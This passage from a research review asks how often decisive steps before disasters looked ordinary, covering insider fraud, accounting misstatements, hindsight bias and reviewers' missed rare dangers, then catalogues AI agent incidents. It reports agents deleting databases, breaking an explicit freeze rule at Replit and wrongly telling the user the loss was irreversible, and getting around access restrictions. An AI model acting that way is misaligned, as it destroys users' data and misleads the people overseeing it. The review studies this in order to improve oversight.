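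In 20 of the 23 incidents (87 percent), the insiders used simple, legitimate commands. Two credit union employees, for example, were allowed to alter credit reports when the company received new information. They took payment to remove bad marks from some customers' reports and add invented good ones. Someone watching their screens would have seen what looked like their normal work. To catch them, a reviewer would have needed to ask what information justified each change.

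The time and place usually looked normal as well. The U.S. Secret Service's *Secret Service and Cert Coordination Center Release Comprehensive Report Analyzing Insider Threats* adds that insiders carried out 83 percent of the incidents from inside the organisation during normal business hours. The insiders were authorised users with active accounts in 78 percent of the incidents. Randazzo and colleagues noted that most intrusion detection tools are not designed to detect this kind of incident.

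Of all the counts, this one comes closest to what a reviewer of single actions would see. But a legitimate command does not always look ordinary. An information systems specialist who had just lost his job logged in that evening and typed commands until the system shut down. A reviewer who knew he no longer worked there would have stopped him at the first command, however normal it was. The 87 percent figure is therefore probably too high for a reviewer who knows who is typing and why.

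Sometimes the evidence is in the order of the steps. A manager of credit card accounts changed the address on one of them, ordered a new card and PIN, withdrew cash and then restored the original information. Changing an address and ordering a card are both routine, but changing the address back just after withdrawing cash with the new card is much stranger. An administrator found the fraud by noticing suspicious transactions and tracing them through the logs.

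Randazzo and colleagues also report that insiders planned 81 percent of the incidents, that someone else knew at least part of the plan or activity in 85 percent, and that the planning was noticeable in 31 percent. They describe these as shares of incidents, but the percentages match whole numbers only if they are shares of the 26 insiders (21, 22 and 8 people).

The 85 percent is a poor measure of missed warnings, because most of the people who knew had no reason to give one. In 74 percent of the incidents, they included accomplices or others who stood to benefit. Co-workers knew something in 22 percent. The 31 percent is a better guide to what an honest observer might have seen. Some of that behaviour, such as stealing administrators' passwords, was plainly alarming. Other signs were much weaker. Before the incident, 27 percent of the insiders had worried a supervisor or colleague, sometimes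 by complaining more about their salary or using a cell phone more at the office.

In one case, a bank's auditors raised concerns about a currency trader, but the trader's supervisor also ran the auditing department. The auditors were told to stop complaining because the trader might get frustrated and quit. The trader had also written much of the software for recording and auditing the trades. A coder classifying the case only by the commands he used would miss that auditors had already objected.

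People outside the security staff detected 61 percent of the incidents, and customers alone detected 35 percent. Auditing and monitoring detected 22 percent. After an incident was detected, system logs helped identify the culprit in 17 of the 18 cases with data. The evidence was usually in the records, but nobody had a reason to read that part of them until a customer complained or a system failed.

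Randazzo and colleagues drew their cases from news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and warned that they could say nothing about unreported cases. Companies often keep such incidents quiet, and some thefts presumably go undetected. The undetected ones probably looked at least as ordinary as those in the sample, which would make the 87 percent figure too low for insider harm in general. The cases are also more than twenty years old, and monitoring tools have changed since then, but many of those tools would still have difficulty flagging a permitted command from the right account at the right time of day.

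### Accounts that began too optimistically

Company accounts require many estimates, so a decisive step toward false accounts can look like an ordinary judgement about the future. Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, studied 49 American firms that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, had accused of misstating their accounts. Both researchers independently read all the enforcement releases, which dated from 1996 to 2003.

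They classified 13 cases as frauds because the SEC said the main motive was personal gain and made at least one executive give up the proceeds. They called the other 36 cases "misreporting". In 26 of these, the main motive was to meet a budget, a forecast or investors' expectations, and in six it was to raise the share price before seeking outside finance. At least one executive went to jail in over 45 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent of the misreporting cases.

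Schrand and Zechman argue that the misreporting cases began with an optimistic misstatement that was not necessarily intentional. Suppose a manager expects a customer to pay $10 million next year and records it as revenue now. If the customer never pays, next year's accounts start $10 million behind. The manager must then admit the mistake or cover it with a misstatement larger than $10 million, because investors also expect growth. In the misreporting firms, the median misstatement grew by 18 percent from the first year to the second and by another 26 percent from the second to the third, though many cases did not last three years. The frauds showed no such steady increase.

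This resembles the drift Rasmussen described, and an auditor who compares the figures only with last year's may notice nothing unusual. The best time to object is at the start, when the error is smallest and the manager may sincerely believe the forecast.

Unlike the accident studies, this one has a comparison group. Schrand and Zechman matched each misreporting firm with a company of similar size in the same or a related industry that had not been accused of misreporting. With the misstatements removed, median income in the first year of misreporting fell by 38 percent at the misreporting firms and 31 percent at the matched firms. This difference is too small to suggest that the misreporting firms had worse luck, so they seem to have described similar results more optimistically. Auditors could not have made this exact comparison at the time, because it relies on corrections that the firms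 published later, but they might have asked why a client's reported profits were holding up when its rivals' were not.

The evidence that the executives were overconfident is mixed. The misreporting firms were hiring even as their performance declined, which suggests that managers expected business to recover. The executives' pay was also consistent with a theory about mildly overconfident executives. But they generally did not differ from executives at the matched firms in education or gender, which are more objective indicators of overconfidence. In a separate sample of 92 technology firms, eight of which had faced SEC releases, executives with higher overconfidence scores were more likely to work for an accused firm.

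The three-quarters figure comes from sorting cases by motive and penalty, so it doesn't show that three quarters of accounting scandals begin innocently. The researchers allow that the first misstatement may have been a small, deliberate exaggeration. They also say that the misstatements the SEC alleged were intentional, even in the misreporting cases. Honest errors can also be easier to spot than lies, since an auditor may recognise that a sincere manager's forecast is absurd but be deceived by a careful liar.

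Schrand and Zechman also checked whether the misreporting firms had weaker supervision. They found no significant differences in board size, board composition or the presence of large shareholders, but they did find weak evidence that outside directors at the misreporting firms sat on more other boards. These results suggest that an outsider could not have picked out the misreporting firms from how their boards were set up, though with so few firms and such rough measures, they do not show that supervision is useless.

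### Warning signs around 2,402 frauds

By far the largest collection is the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), which analyses 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own organisations, from 143 countries and territories. *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening as Fraud Prevention* (2026), in the magazine Security Management, reports that organisations typically took 12 months to detect a fraud. They detected 43 percent of the cases through tips, 55 percent of which came from employees. Employees' tips therefore exposed a little under a quarter of all the frauds.

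A tip shows that somebody recognised something, but not when. In a typical case the culprit had been committing fraud for a year, perhaps submitting a false invoice each month, and an approver had passed every one. The invoices may not have looked ordinary for all that time, because the delay includes time when nobody was looking. Organisations with a formal way to report suspicions detected fraud after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the reporting system may not explain the whole gap. The association also found that active methods, such as reconciling accounts, can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones. So at least some of these frauds could probably have been recognised much earlier.

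Eighty-four percent of the culprits had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. The most common were living beyond their means (39 percent) and financial difficulties (29 percent). Others included irritability (11 percent) and divorce or family problems (9 percent). These signs concern the person, so they do not show that any particular payment is false.

The warning signs are also common among people who steal nothing. Suppose a company has 10,000 honest employees and 25 fraudsters, and at least one sign appears in 30 percent of the honest employees and 84 percent of the fraudsters. Of the 3,021 employees with a sign, 21 would be fraudsters. That is about 1 in 144, compared with about 1 in 1,750 among employees without a sign. The signs would help an auditor decide where to look first, but the company could not sensibly block the work of 3,000 honest employees to stop 21 fraudsters.

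The association's figures also depend on when the evidence was gathered. Background checks before hiring turned up no warning sign for 88 percent of the fraudsters, and 85 percent had no known history of discipline for fraud. The behavioural signs come from descriptions of people already known to be fraudsters, and that knowledge can change how colleagues remember their behaviour. Some of the signs also develop only after hiring, so the two sets of figures do not contradict each other.

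### Why the figures cannot be averaged

The main results in the table have different units, and each would matter to a different reviewer.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Result | Bearing on recognisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagenaar and Groeneweg | Human errors in 100 accidents at sea | Not recognisable as errors beforehand | Direct, at least for the people who made them |
| Uchida, in Barnett | Causes of 173 ship-engine accidents | Up to 45% violations | A reviewer who knew the rule could see the breach, but it may have been routine |
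| Macrae | Planning failures in 15 groundings | 82% broke the planning rule | Anyone who asked for the plan could see the breach, but safe passages may have had it too |
| Baker and McCafferty, in Barnett | Accidents in five countries' databases | 80–85% dominated by human error | None, because the category mixes obvious and hidden errors |
| Randazzo and colleagues | Commands in 23 insider incidents | 87% simple and legitimate | Close, for a reviewer who sees only the command |
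| Randazzo and colleagues | Planning by 26 insiders | 31% noticeable | Close, for colleagues before the incident |
| Schrand and Zechman | Motives and penalties at 49 accused firms | 73% misreporting, 27% fraud | Indirect, because intent is a separate matter |
| Security Management | Time to detection in 2,402 frauds | Typically 12 months | Indirect, because it includes time when nobody looked |
| Security Management | How organisations detected the same frauds | 43% by tip | Shows that somebody eventually recognised a problem |
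| Security Management | Behaviour of the culprits | 84% showed a warning sign | Concerns the person, and investigators already knew the outcome |

A theft can involve both a legitimate command and warning signs, so the 87 percent for the first and the 84 percent for the second do not conflict. For example, a clerk can pay a false invoice with the same command as a real one and also drive a car that no clerk could afford. The payment looks ordinary to a reviewer who sees only payments, but the clerk looks suspicious to a colleague who sees the car. Averaging the two percentages would not be meaningful because they measure different things.

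Weighting the studies by size would make a pooled result worse. The association's collection has 24 times as many cases as Wagenaar and Groeneweg's, so it would dominate, although its figures are less relevant to whether a particular step was recognisable. The samples also have different gaps. The association's figures exclude frauds that nobody detected, while shipping investigators seldom miss a wreck but have no records of careless voyages that ended safely.

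The same disaster can count as a violation or as an ordinary step, depending on what a study codes. A study like Uchida's would count the lost customer ledger as a violation, because a technician silenced an alert against the rules. A study that coded commands, as Randazzo and colleagues did, would count it as a simple, legitimate command, because the administrator deleted old files in the usual way.

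## Experiments on hindsight and on noticing danger

Nearly everyone who has judged whether a decisive step was recognisable already knew that it had ended in disaster, such as a ship sinking or a bank failing. Experimenters can measure the effect of this knowledge by giving two groups the same facts, telling only one how things ended, and comparing their judgements. They can also hide a danger among many harmless cases and count how often people miss it.

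### A war with five versions

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began this research in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes how students in Israel read a short passage on an event they knew little about. One passage was about a war that broke out in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 fighters, but the mountains suited their way of fighting and the British were used to plains.

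The students estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups. The table gives the average estimates, in percent.

| Outcome the group read about | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no settlement | Stalemate, settlement |
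|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 21.3 | 32.3 | 12.3 |
| British victory | 57.2 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 30.3 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 25.7 | 17.0 | 48.0 | 9.9 |
| Stalemate, settlement | 33.0 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 27.0 |

Each group that was told an outcome thought it more likely than the uninformed group did. Fischhoff found the same pattern with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy patients. In all 24 comparisons, the reported outcome seemed more likely to people who had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its estimated odds (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not).

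That might be sensible, because the result of a war is some evidence of who was likely to win it. So in a second experiment Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not been told. In a third experiment, students guessed how other, uninformed students had answered, and knowing the outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points. An accident investigator makes a similar guess when working out what a competent crew would have thought.

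Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of importance, this fact scored 5.78 among students who believed the British had won, 4.28 among those who didn't know the outcome and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. An investigator who picks one warning out of a long file may likewise think it important only because they know the accident happened.

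Memory can shift in the same way. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they thought had happened. This is a reason to be careful with what the Reagan National controllers remembered about their proposal to move the helicopter route.

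Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues that found the bias in 890 participants, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. But *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), a study of 431 people in Brazil whose plan was registered in advance, found no significant difference. Combining all its comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its title and main result are so similar to the Brazilian study's that the two may describe the same data.

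In a blog post, Rubin quotes a 2026 paper by Blank and colleagues, which concludes that researchers have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. The bias probably exists but varies with the people and the material, so experiments that resemble an accident inquiry are more useful here than more versions of the Gurkha war experiment.

### The same bridge before and after a flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, used a decision much closer to those in accident reports. A city had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch it in winter. Ice or debris could jam under the bridge and cause a flood, but an operator could prevent this by raising the bridge.

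American courts often judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by its size, L. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B<P\times L$$

The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do about $1 million of damage, so the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent.

Seventy-six Stanford students heard essentially the same testimony from six witnesses. Some heard it at a planning meeting, before the city had decided whether to have an operator. The others heard it at a trial, after the city had gone without one and a barge had jammed under the bridge, flooding a bakery. The judge told the trial group to consider only what the city could have known when it made the decision.

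Of the 25 students at the planning meeting, who didn't know about the flood, 6 (24 percent) wanted to hire the operator. Of the 51 at the trial, who did know, 29 (57 percent) held the city liable for not having hired one.

The judge also warned 25 of the 51 students at the trial about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have gone differently. The warning made almost no difference, and 56 percent of the students who heard it held the city liable, compared with 58 percent of the rest. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the methods that had worked in earlier studies made people state or list reasons why something else might have happened. Reminding investigators about hindsight is probably not enough.

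The students at the planning meeting seem to have had the better argument. According to one witness, the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, or about 8 percent. It had never reached the height of the new bridge, and a flood would also have required something to jam underneath. But Kamin and Rachlinski allow that people may underestimate dangers that have not happened yet. If so, part of the gap between the groups arose because the students looking forward underestimated the risk and those at the trial did not.

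The setting may also have contributed to the gap, because a trial, unlike a planning meeting, is about blame. This matters little for accident files, since official inquiries are often about blame too.

### Identical care and different injuries

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, studied specialists rather than students. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 cases where a patient had come to harm. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and the anaesthetists did not know the purpose of the study.

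Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The difference was significant in 15 of the 21 cases. AHRQ's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011), a summary from a US government health agency, says that reviewers were about 30 percent more likely to judge the care substandard when the outcome was severe. That is a different claim, partly because reviewers could also answer that a case was impossible to judge.

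Every patient in these cases was harmed to some degree, so the experiment did not compare hindsight with foresight. But it suggests that the same action looks worse when it led to a disaster than when it led to a minor accident. If so, researchers who study famous disasters will find more steps that "should have been recognised" than researchers who study small incidents, even if the steps were equally hard to recognise.

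The anaesthetists may also have shown *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result. This can happen even when everybody agrees on the risks. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, told 692 people about a man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and probably add five years to his life, but 8 percent of patients die from it. Participants then read that the operation had succeeded or failed, and rated the decision to operate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

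The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Forty-four people said that one should not take the outcome into account, but their ratings still averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. The experiment was a preregistered repeat of one from 1988 that had only 20 participants, but the repeat used one of the original 15 scenarios.

Most of the participants thought that the outcome *should* count when judging a decision. So someone who calls a decision bad after a disaster may not mean that the decision-maker could have foreseen it. A researcher who wants to know whether a step was recognisable as dangerous should ask what a reviewer could have seen, rather than whether the decision was good, because people may take the outcome into account when answering the second question.

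### Blaming the worker or the assembly line

An investigator has to choose a step before judging it, usually by asking what would have prevented the accident. Morris, Moore and Sim (1999), in *Choosing remedies after accidents*, studied this choice with a story about a lawn mower factory. After the factory changed products, mowers arrived at the workers' stations unevenly, so workers began reaching up the line for the next one, although the foreman had warned against it. One worker, Paul, lost his balance while reaching and caused a mower to fall on some delicate instruments.

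When 58 management students were asked to complete a sentence beginning "If only", 47 percent changed Paul's action and 40 percent changed the assembly line. Earlier research had also found that people often imagine undoing an accident by changing what somebody did, but a slight majority of these students changed something else.

The change students imagined affected the remedy they proposed. Of those who had imagined Paul acting differently, 56 percent proposed changing the workers' behaviour, compared with 13 percent of those who had imagined a change to the line. When a separate group considered both remedies carefully, only 13 percent rated changing the workers as the better one. In another experiment, the researchers chose whether participants wrote their "if only" sentence about the worker or the line. Changing the workers was the favourite remedy of 24 percent of those who wrote about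 the worker and 9 percent of those who wrote about the line.

The counterfactual test for a decisive step is itself an "if only" question, so it can narrow an investigation in the same way. An investigator who picks Paul's reach as the decisive step will record something the foreman had warned against, while one who picks the redesign of the line will record what probably looked like a normal change of product. Dekker's *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* describes an approach to accident research that treats human error as something to explain rather than as the explanation. That approach would lead an investigator from Paul to the assembly line.

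Changing a human action in thought can also single out an ordinary step, such as the deletion in the ledger case.

### How far the case files may be off

Hindsight bias makes steps look more recognisable as dangerous than they were at the time, so case files probably understate how often decisive steps looked ordinary.

For a rough idea of the size, suppose investigators judge that 60 of 100 decisive steps were recognisable. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If knowing the outcome had doubled the odds, as it did on average in Fischhoff's first experiment, reviewers without that knowledge would have called only about 43 of the steps recognisable. The flood experiment implies a larger correction:

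$$\frac{29/22}{6/19}\approx 4.2$$

The odds that a student thought the city should have hired the operator were about 4.2 times as high after the flood as before it. Dividing odds of 1.5 (60 in 100) by 4.2 gives odds of about 0.36, or about 26 recognisable steps out of 100.

Neither correction is reliable. Fischhoff's students estimated the probability of an outcome, which is not quite the same as judging whether a step was recognisable. The flood experiment had so few participants that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 12, which would leave anywhere from 51 recognisable steps down to 11. The Brazilian replication would justify hardly any correction. It is reasonable to treat 60 as too high, but not to replace it with a precise lower number.

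The correction may need to be larger for disasters that seemed very unlikely. Fischhoff found that telling people an outcome had happened multiplied the odds they gave it, and by more when the outcome had seemed less likely beforehand. However, the least likely outcome in the experiment had an average estimate of 6 percent, and most disasters seem far less likely than that beforehand.

These corrections apply to later judgements that a step was recognisably dangerous, but not in the same way to evidence that someone recognised the danger at the time. Thiokol's engineers argued against launching Challenger, and hindsight cannot change what they said. It can only affect how hard investigators look for such objections and how much weight they give them.

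Researchers who code published accident reports inherit some of the writers' bias. *I knew it all along*, a dissertation on hindsight bias, found that the distortion in a written account is related to its author's bias, and that reading a distorted account can increase the reader's bias. Two coders may therefore agree that a step was obviously dangerous because they have both read the same slanted description. A better test would be to give them only the original records up to the moment of the step.

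### Dangers that seldom appear

People who watch for danger as it arises face a different problem, because nearly everything they see is safe. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

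Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, give three possible reasons why people miss targets more often when they are rare. People may stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, or be less drawn to the features that targets have. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that in some tasks people may simply get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button and press it too quickly. A reviewer who approves hundreds of requests in a row could presumably start approving too quickly for the same reason.

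Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, points out that when targets are rare, people can raise fewer false alarms as well as make fewer correct detections. A watcher who raises very few false alarms is therefore not necessarily a good one. Cox compares this with another effect, in which people widen their idea of what counts as a target as clear examples become scarce. That would lead to more false alarms, so rarity doesn't always make people less suspicious.

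Experts miss rare targets too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which professionals examined the same breast cancers in two settings. They missed 30 percent during normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12 percent when cancers were common. Because the images were the same, the difference cannot come from cancers that were impossible to see.

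Scientific American's article on this work, *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, suggests that about half of the cancers missed in screening might be missed because cancers are rare. It also warns that the researchers specially selected the cases, so the 30 percent does not measure how well the hospital normally does.

The rarity of each kind of danger matters as well as the rarity of danger overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Someone can be good at catching common dangers and still miss most of the unusual ones. An organisation that measures its reviewers by their overall detection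 rate would not notice this, because common dangers account for most of that rate.

The targets people missed in these experiments were visible, and people can identify them when they look carefully. So when a reviewer in an accident file approved the decisive step without comment, the step may have looked ordinary, or it may have carried a visible warning that the reviewer missed after months of seeing nothing wrong.

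### Attempts to make people notice

Many obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker and colleagues list studies that used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, or that made people wait before answering. Neither method removed the effect. Filming people while they searched improved their detection overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Having two people do the search has produced mixed results.

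One change of instructions did eliminate the effect. People had to pick the item that most resembled a target, rather than say whether a target was present. But this meant they picked an item on every trial, including the vast majority with no target. When other researchers also had people decide whether the item they picked was really a target, the effect came back.

Wolfe and colleagues had more success with a short burst of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right. Becker and colleagues compared this with scattering test items through the whole session. Their 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. In the control condition, students saw 250 displays, 10 percent of which contained a T. The other condition added 50 displays with feedback to 250 similar ones, either in one block or spread throughout. Both methods improved detection of the real targets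 by a similar amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. Students also took longer to decide that no target was present, about 3.0 seconds compared with 2.8.

The benefit depended on what the test items looked like. In a second experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os, and their detection of each letter improved in line with how often it appeared among the test items. Later experiments suggested that test items help by making people expect that kind of target, rather than through feedback. A test programme built from last year's accidents would therefore prepare people poorly for a new kind of accident.

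Test items also have to be fairly common to change people's expectations. The 50 scattered items raised the share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 percent. If 1 real action in 10,000 is dangerous, raising the share of dangerous items to 10 percent would take about 1,100 test items for every 10,000 real actions. Nobody has established that reviewers need a share as high as 10 percent, but a few tests a year would be far fewer than these students saw.

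*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's bursts of common targets also increased false alarms, which are a problem in radiology. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test items into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image.

### Wrongdoing that grows slowly

A danger can also be hard to notice because it grows in small stages, as the theories of drift predict. But most experiments on gradual wrongdoing have studied the people who commit it rather than those who are supposed to notice it.

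In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) gave people chances to cheat over several rounds of a task. People whose potential gain from cheating grew gradually ended up cheating more than people who were suddenly offered a large gain. The researchers attributed this to moral disengagement, in which people find excuses for acting against their own standards. People who have already excused a small lie can use the same excuse for a bigger one.

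*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments with a bribery game in which participants were more likely to commit severe bribery when the chance came abruptly than when they had first engaged in a milder form. The researchers kept the payoffs constant, so a bigger reward for the abrupt bribe does not explain the result.

Both results could be right, because cheating on a task and bribing an official are different acts, and a single severe act may be easier to justify than a series of them. Together, the results show that serious wrongdoing does not have to begin with small steps. The growing misstatements that Schrand and Zechman found are consistent with a slippery slope, but they may have grown more because each one had to cover the last than because morals weakened.

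Neither experiment tested whether watchers find gradual wrongdoing harder to notice than a sudden severe act.

The best-known study of that question is Gino and Bazerman (2009), *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*. Participants acted as auditors who approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in jars of coins, and they accepted inflated estimates more readily when the inflation had grown gradually. In 2025 Harvard University revoked Francesca Gino's tenure after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in work behind four papers, which she denies. Although the 2009 paper was not one of the four, the claim that watchers miss gradual change needs support from other data.

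The accident record includes some examples of people tolerating a danger that grew gradually, such as NASA's growing tolerance of O-ring damage before the Challenger accident. But the engineers also had ambiguous evidence and were under pressure to launch, so the case cannot show how much of that tolerance came from the gradual increase alone.

### From students to professional reviewers

The results on hindsight carry over to professionals fairly well. The anaesthetists changed their ratings of care when the injury changed, even though they were judging work in their own field. Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier studies that found hindsight bias in surgeons, other physicians and nurses. They also cite one in which students and adults called for jury service showed similar patterns. Accident investigators have more time than these people and can discuss a case with colleagues. That might reduce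 the bias, although Kamin and Rachlinski wrote that nobody yet knew how group discussion affects it.

The mammography experiment is the strongest evidence about rare dangers because the professionals were doing their normal job. Becker and colleagues also cite studies showing the effect in airport security officers and in drivers watching for road hazards. The evidence from drivers is useful because road hazards develop over time, as many accidents do, whereas a mammogram is a still image.

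The exact miss rates from letter searches do not carry over to the review of consequential decisions. A student looking for a T knows what it looks like and spends about three seconds on each display. A reviewer may have several minutes and can ask questions, but often doesn't know what the danger will look like. Not having a clear target probably makes the task harder, while the extra time should make it easier, and no experiment described here measured both effects together. A test in which 1,053 people approved or refused an AI agent's commands is closer to an action-level reviewer's job than a letter search is.

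## Incidents caused by AI agents

An AI agent that deletes a database can leave a complete log, which should give investigators better evidence than they have about a shipwreck, but companies seldom publish these logs. Most public accounts come from the person who lost the data or the company that sold the software, and many quote the agent's own explanation. By 2026, enough accounts had appeared for several groups of researchers to collect them.

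### What the catalogues contain

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected incidents for a project called ROGUE-AI. Their AI agents searched the web in six rounds and found 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026. Other agents compared each report with the most detailed source they could open, corrected 76 reports, and found two that conflicted with their sources. One was a headline about an AI agent deleting a season of a Swedish television show, which the broadcaster blamed on human error. The researchers kept 199 confirmed incidents in which an action chosen by the agent had caused the harm.

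Of the 199 incidents, 89 were researchers' demonstrations of attacks on products, 28 came from AI companies' own tests, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports. The other 72 did harm in real use, and 62 of those had no attacker. The table shows why the agent's action did harm in the 72.

| Root cause | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The agent acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 23 |
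| Unchecked authority | The agent took a high-impact step that would normally need confirmation or a limit | 21 |
| Goal overreach | The agent went outside the scope of its task | 10 |
| Instruction disregard | The agent broke an explicit rule | 7 |
| Other | | 11 |

Two language models labelled the root cause of each incident, and a third settled their disagreements. When the third model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the earlier labels, it assigned the same root cause in 55. If a report named several causes, the models labelled it with the one closest to the agent's decision, so the counts describe late steps and omit earlier ones, such as giving the agent a powerful password. They used "unchecked authority" only when no other cause applied.

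*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) draws on 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, news reports and court records, and merges 602 candidates into 487 records. Of these, 92 are failures without an attacker, and 87 of the 92 did real harm. The registry also covers autonomous physical machines, and only 38 of the 92 failures involve a generative system, such as a language model, that itself took the action. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts depend on who publishes, and that people seldom report a safeguard that worked. They found no information on how safeguards had performed for 390 of the 487 records. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

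The third collection comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and users report problems by opening an "issue". *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gathered 16,586 issues about 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which were relevant, leaving 789, and human readers confirmed 547 as safety failures. In 134 the agent had irreversibly deleted code, data or system files without permission, and in 100 it had got around an access restriction. An issue could count in both groups. The issues leave out harm that nobody noticed, and probably much of the harm that users blamed on themselves. They also often omit the user's exact instructions, so a reader can't always tell what the user had allowed.

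Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a similar difficulty in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, because reports of the 695 incidents they drew from two public repositories rarely recorded whether the agent needed approval to act. They also checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents.

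Like other disaster records, these collections leave out uneventful runs, so they cannot show how dangerous any kind of step is. But they can help test the conjecture that a reviewer would often have seen a destructive-looking final command without seeing what made it wrong, such as its target or the lack of consent, because that information was not in the command. Three well-documented deletions and one example from a company's internal log show where this conjecture holds.

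### A push during a freeze at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a freeze, and according to Analytics India Magazine, a file of directives for the agent included the line "No more changes without explicit permission."

Nolan (2025) reports that the agent then ran some database queries that returned nothing. It later said that it had "panicked" at the apparently empty database, assumed that a "push" would be safe, and run it without asking. The command deleted the data behind the live service. The agent told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried it anyway and got his data back.

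The decisive step is most obviously the push, but it could also be the earlier arrangement that let the agent's development work reach the live database. With separate development and live databases, the same push would have damaged only a test copy.

Nobody seems to have published the exact command. A push normally updates a database's structure to match the program's code, a routine job that need not delete anything. A reviewer who saw only the command might well have approved it, so the first half of the conjecture probably fails here. The second half holds, because the freeze was in Lemkin's instructions and the shared database was in the project's settings. A reviewer who knew about the freeze could have stopped the push without working out what it would do.

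Lemkin had some general doubts about the agent beforehand. Tom's Hardware reports that by the eighth day of his trial, he had learned he would have to work against some of its tendencies. But no one could have known from these doubts which command to refuse.

Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt the incident offline, filling in details that the reports lacked. In their version, a user asks an agent to fix a broken search during a freeze. The agent can check its fix with the standard test command, which looks ordinary because programmers run tests many times a day. But this project's tests use the live database, as a notes file in the project explains, so running them deletes 1,206 records. Five current models deleted the records this way in about half of their runs. In an otherwise identical copy where the tests used a temporary database, none of 15 runs lost any records.

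### A missing file at DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers courses on working with data. In February 2026 he was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and other cloud resources. Terraform records the resources it manages in a *state file*. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes how the deletion came about:

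1. He added the new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, which saved $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, and he overruled it.
2. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and began creating everything again. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, asked why, and stopped the process.
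3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer.
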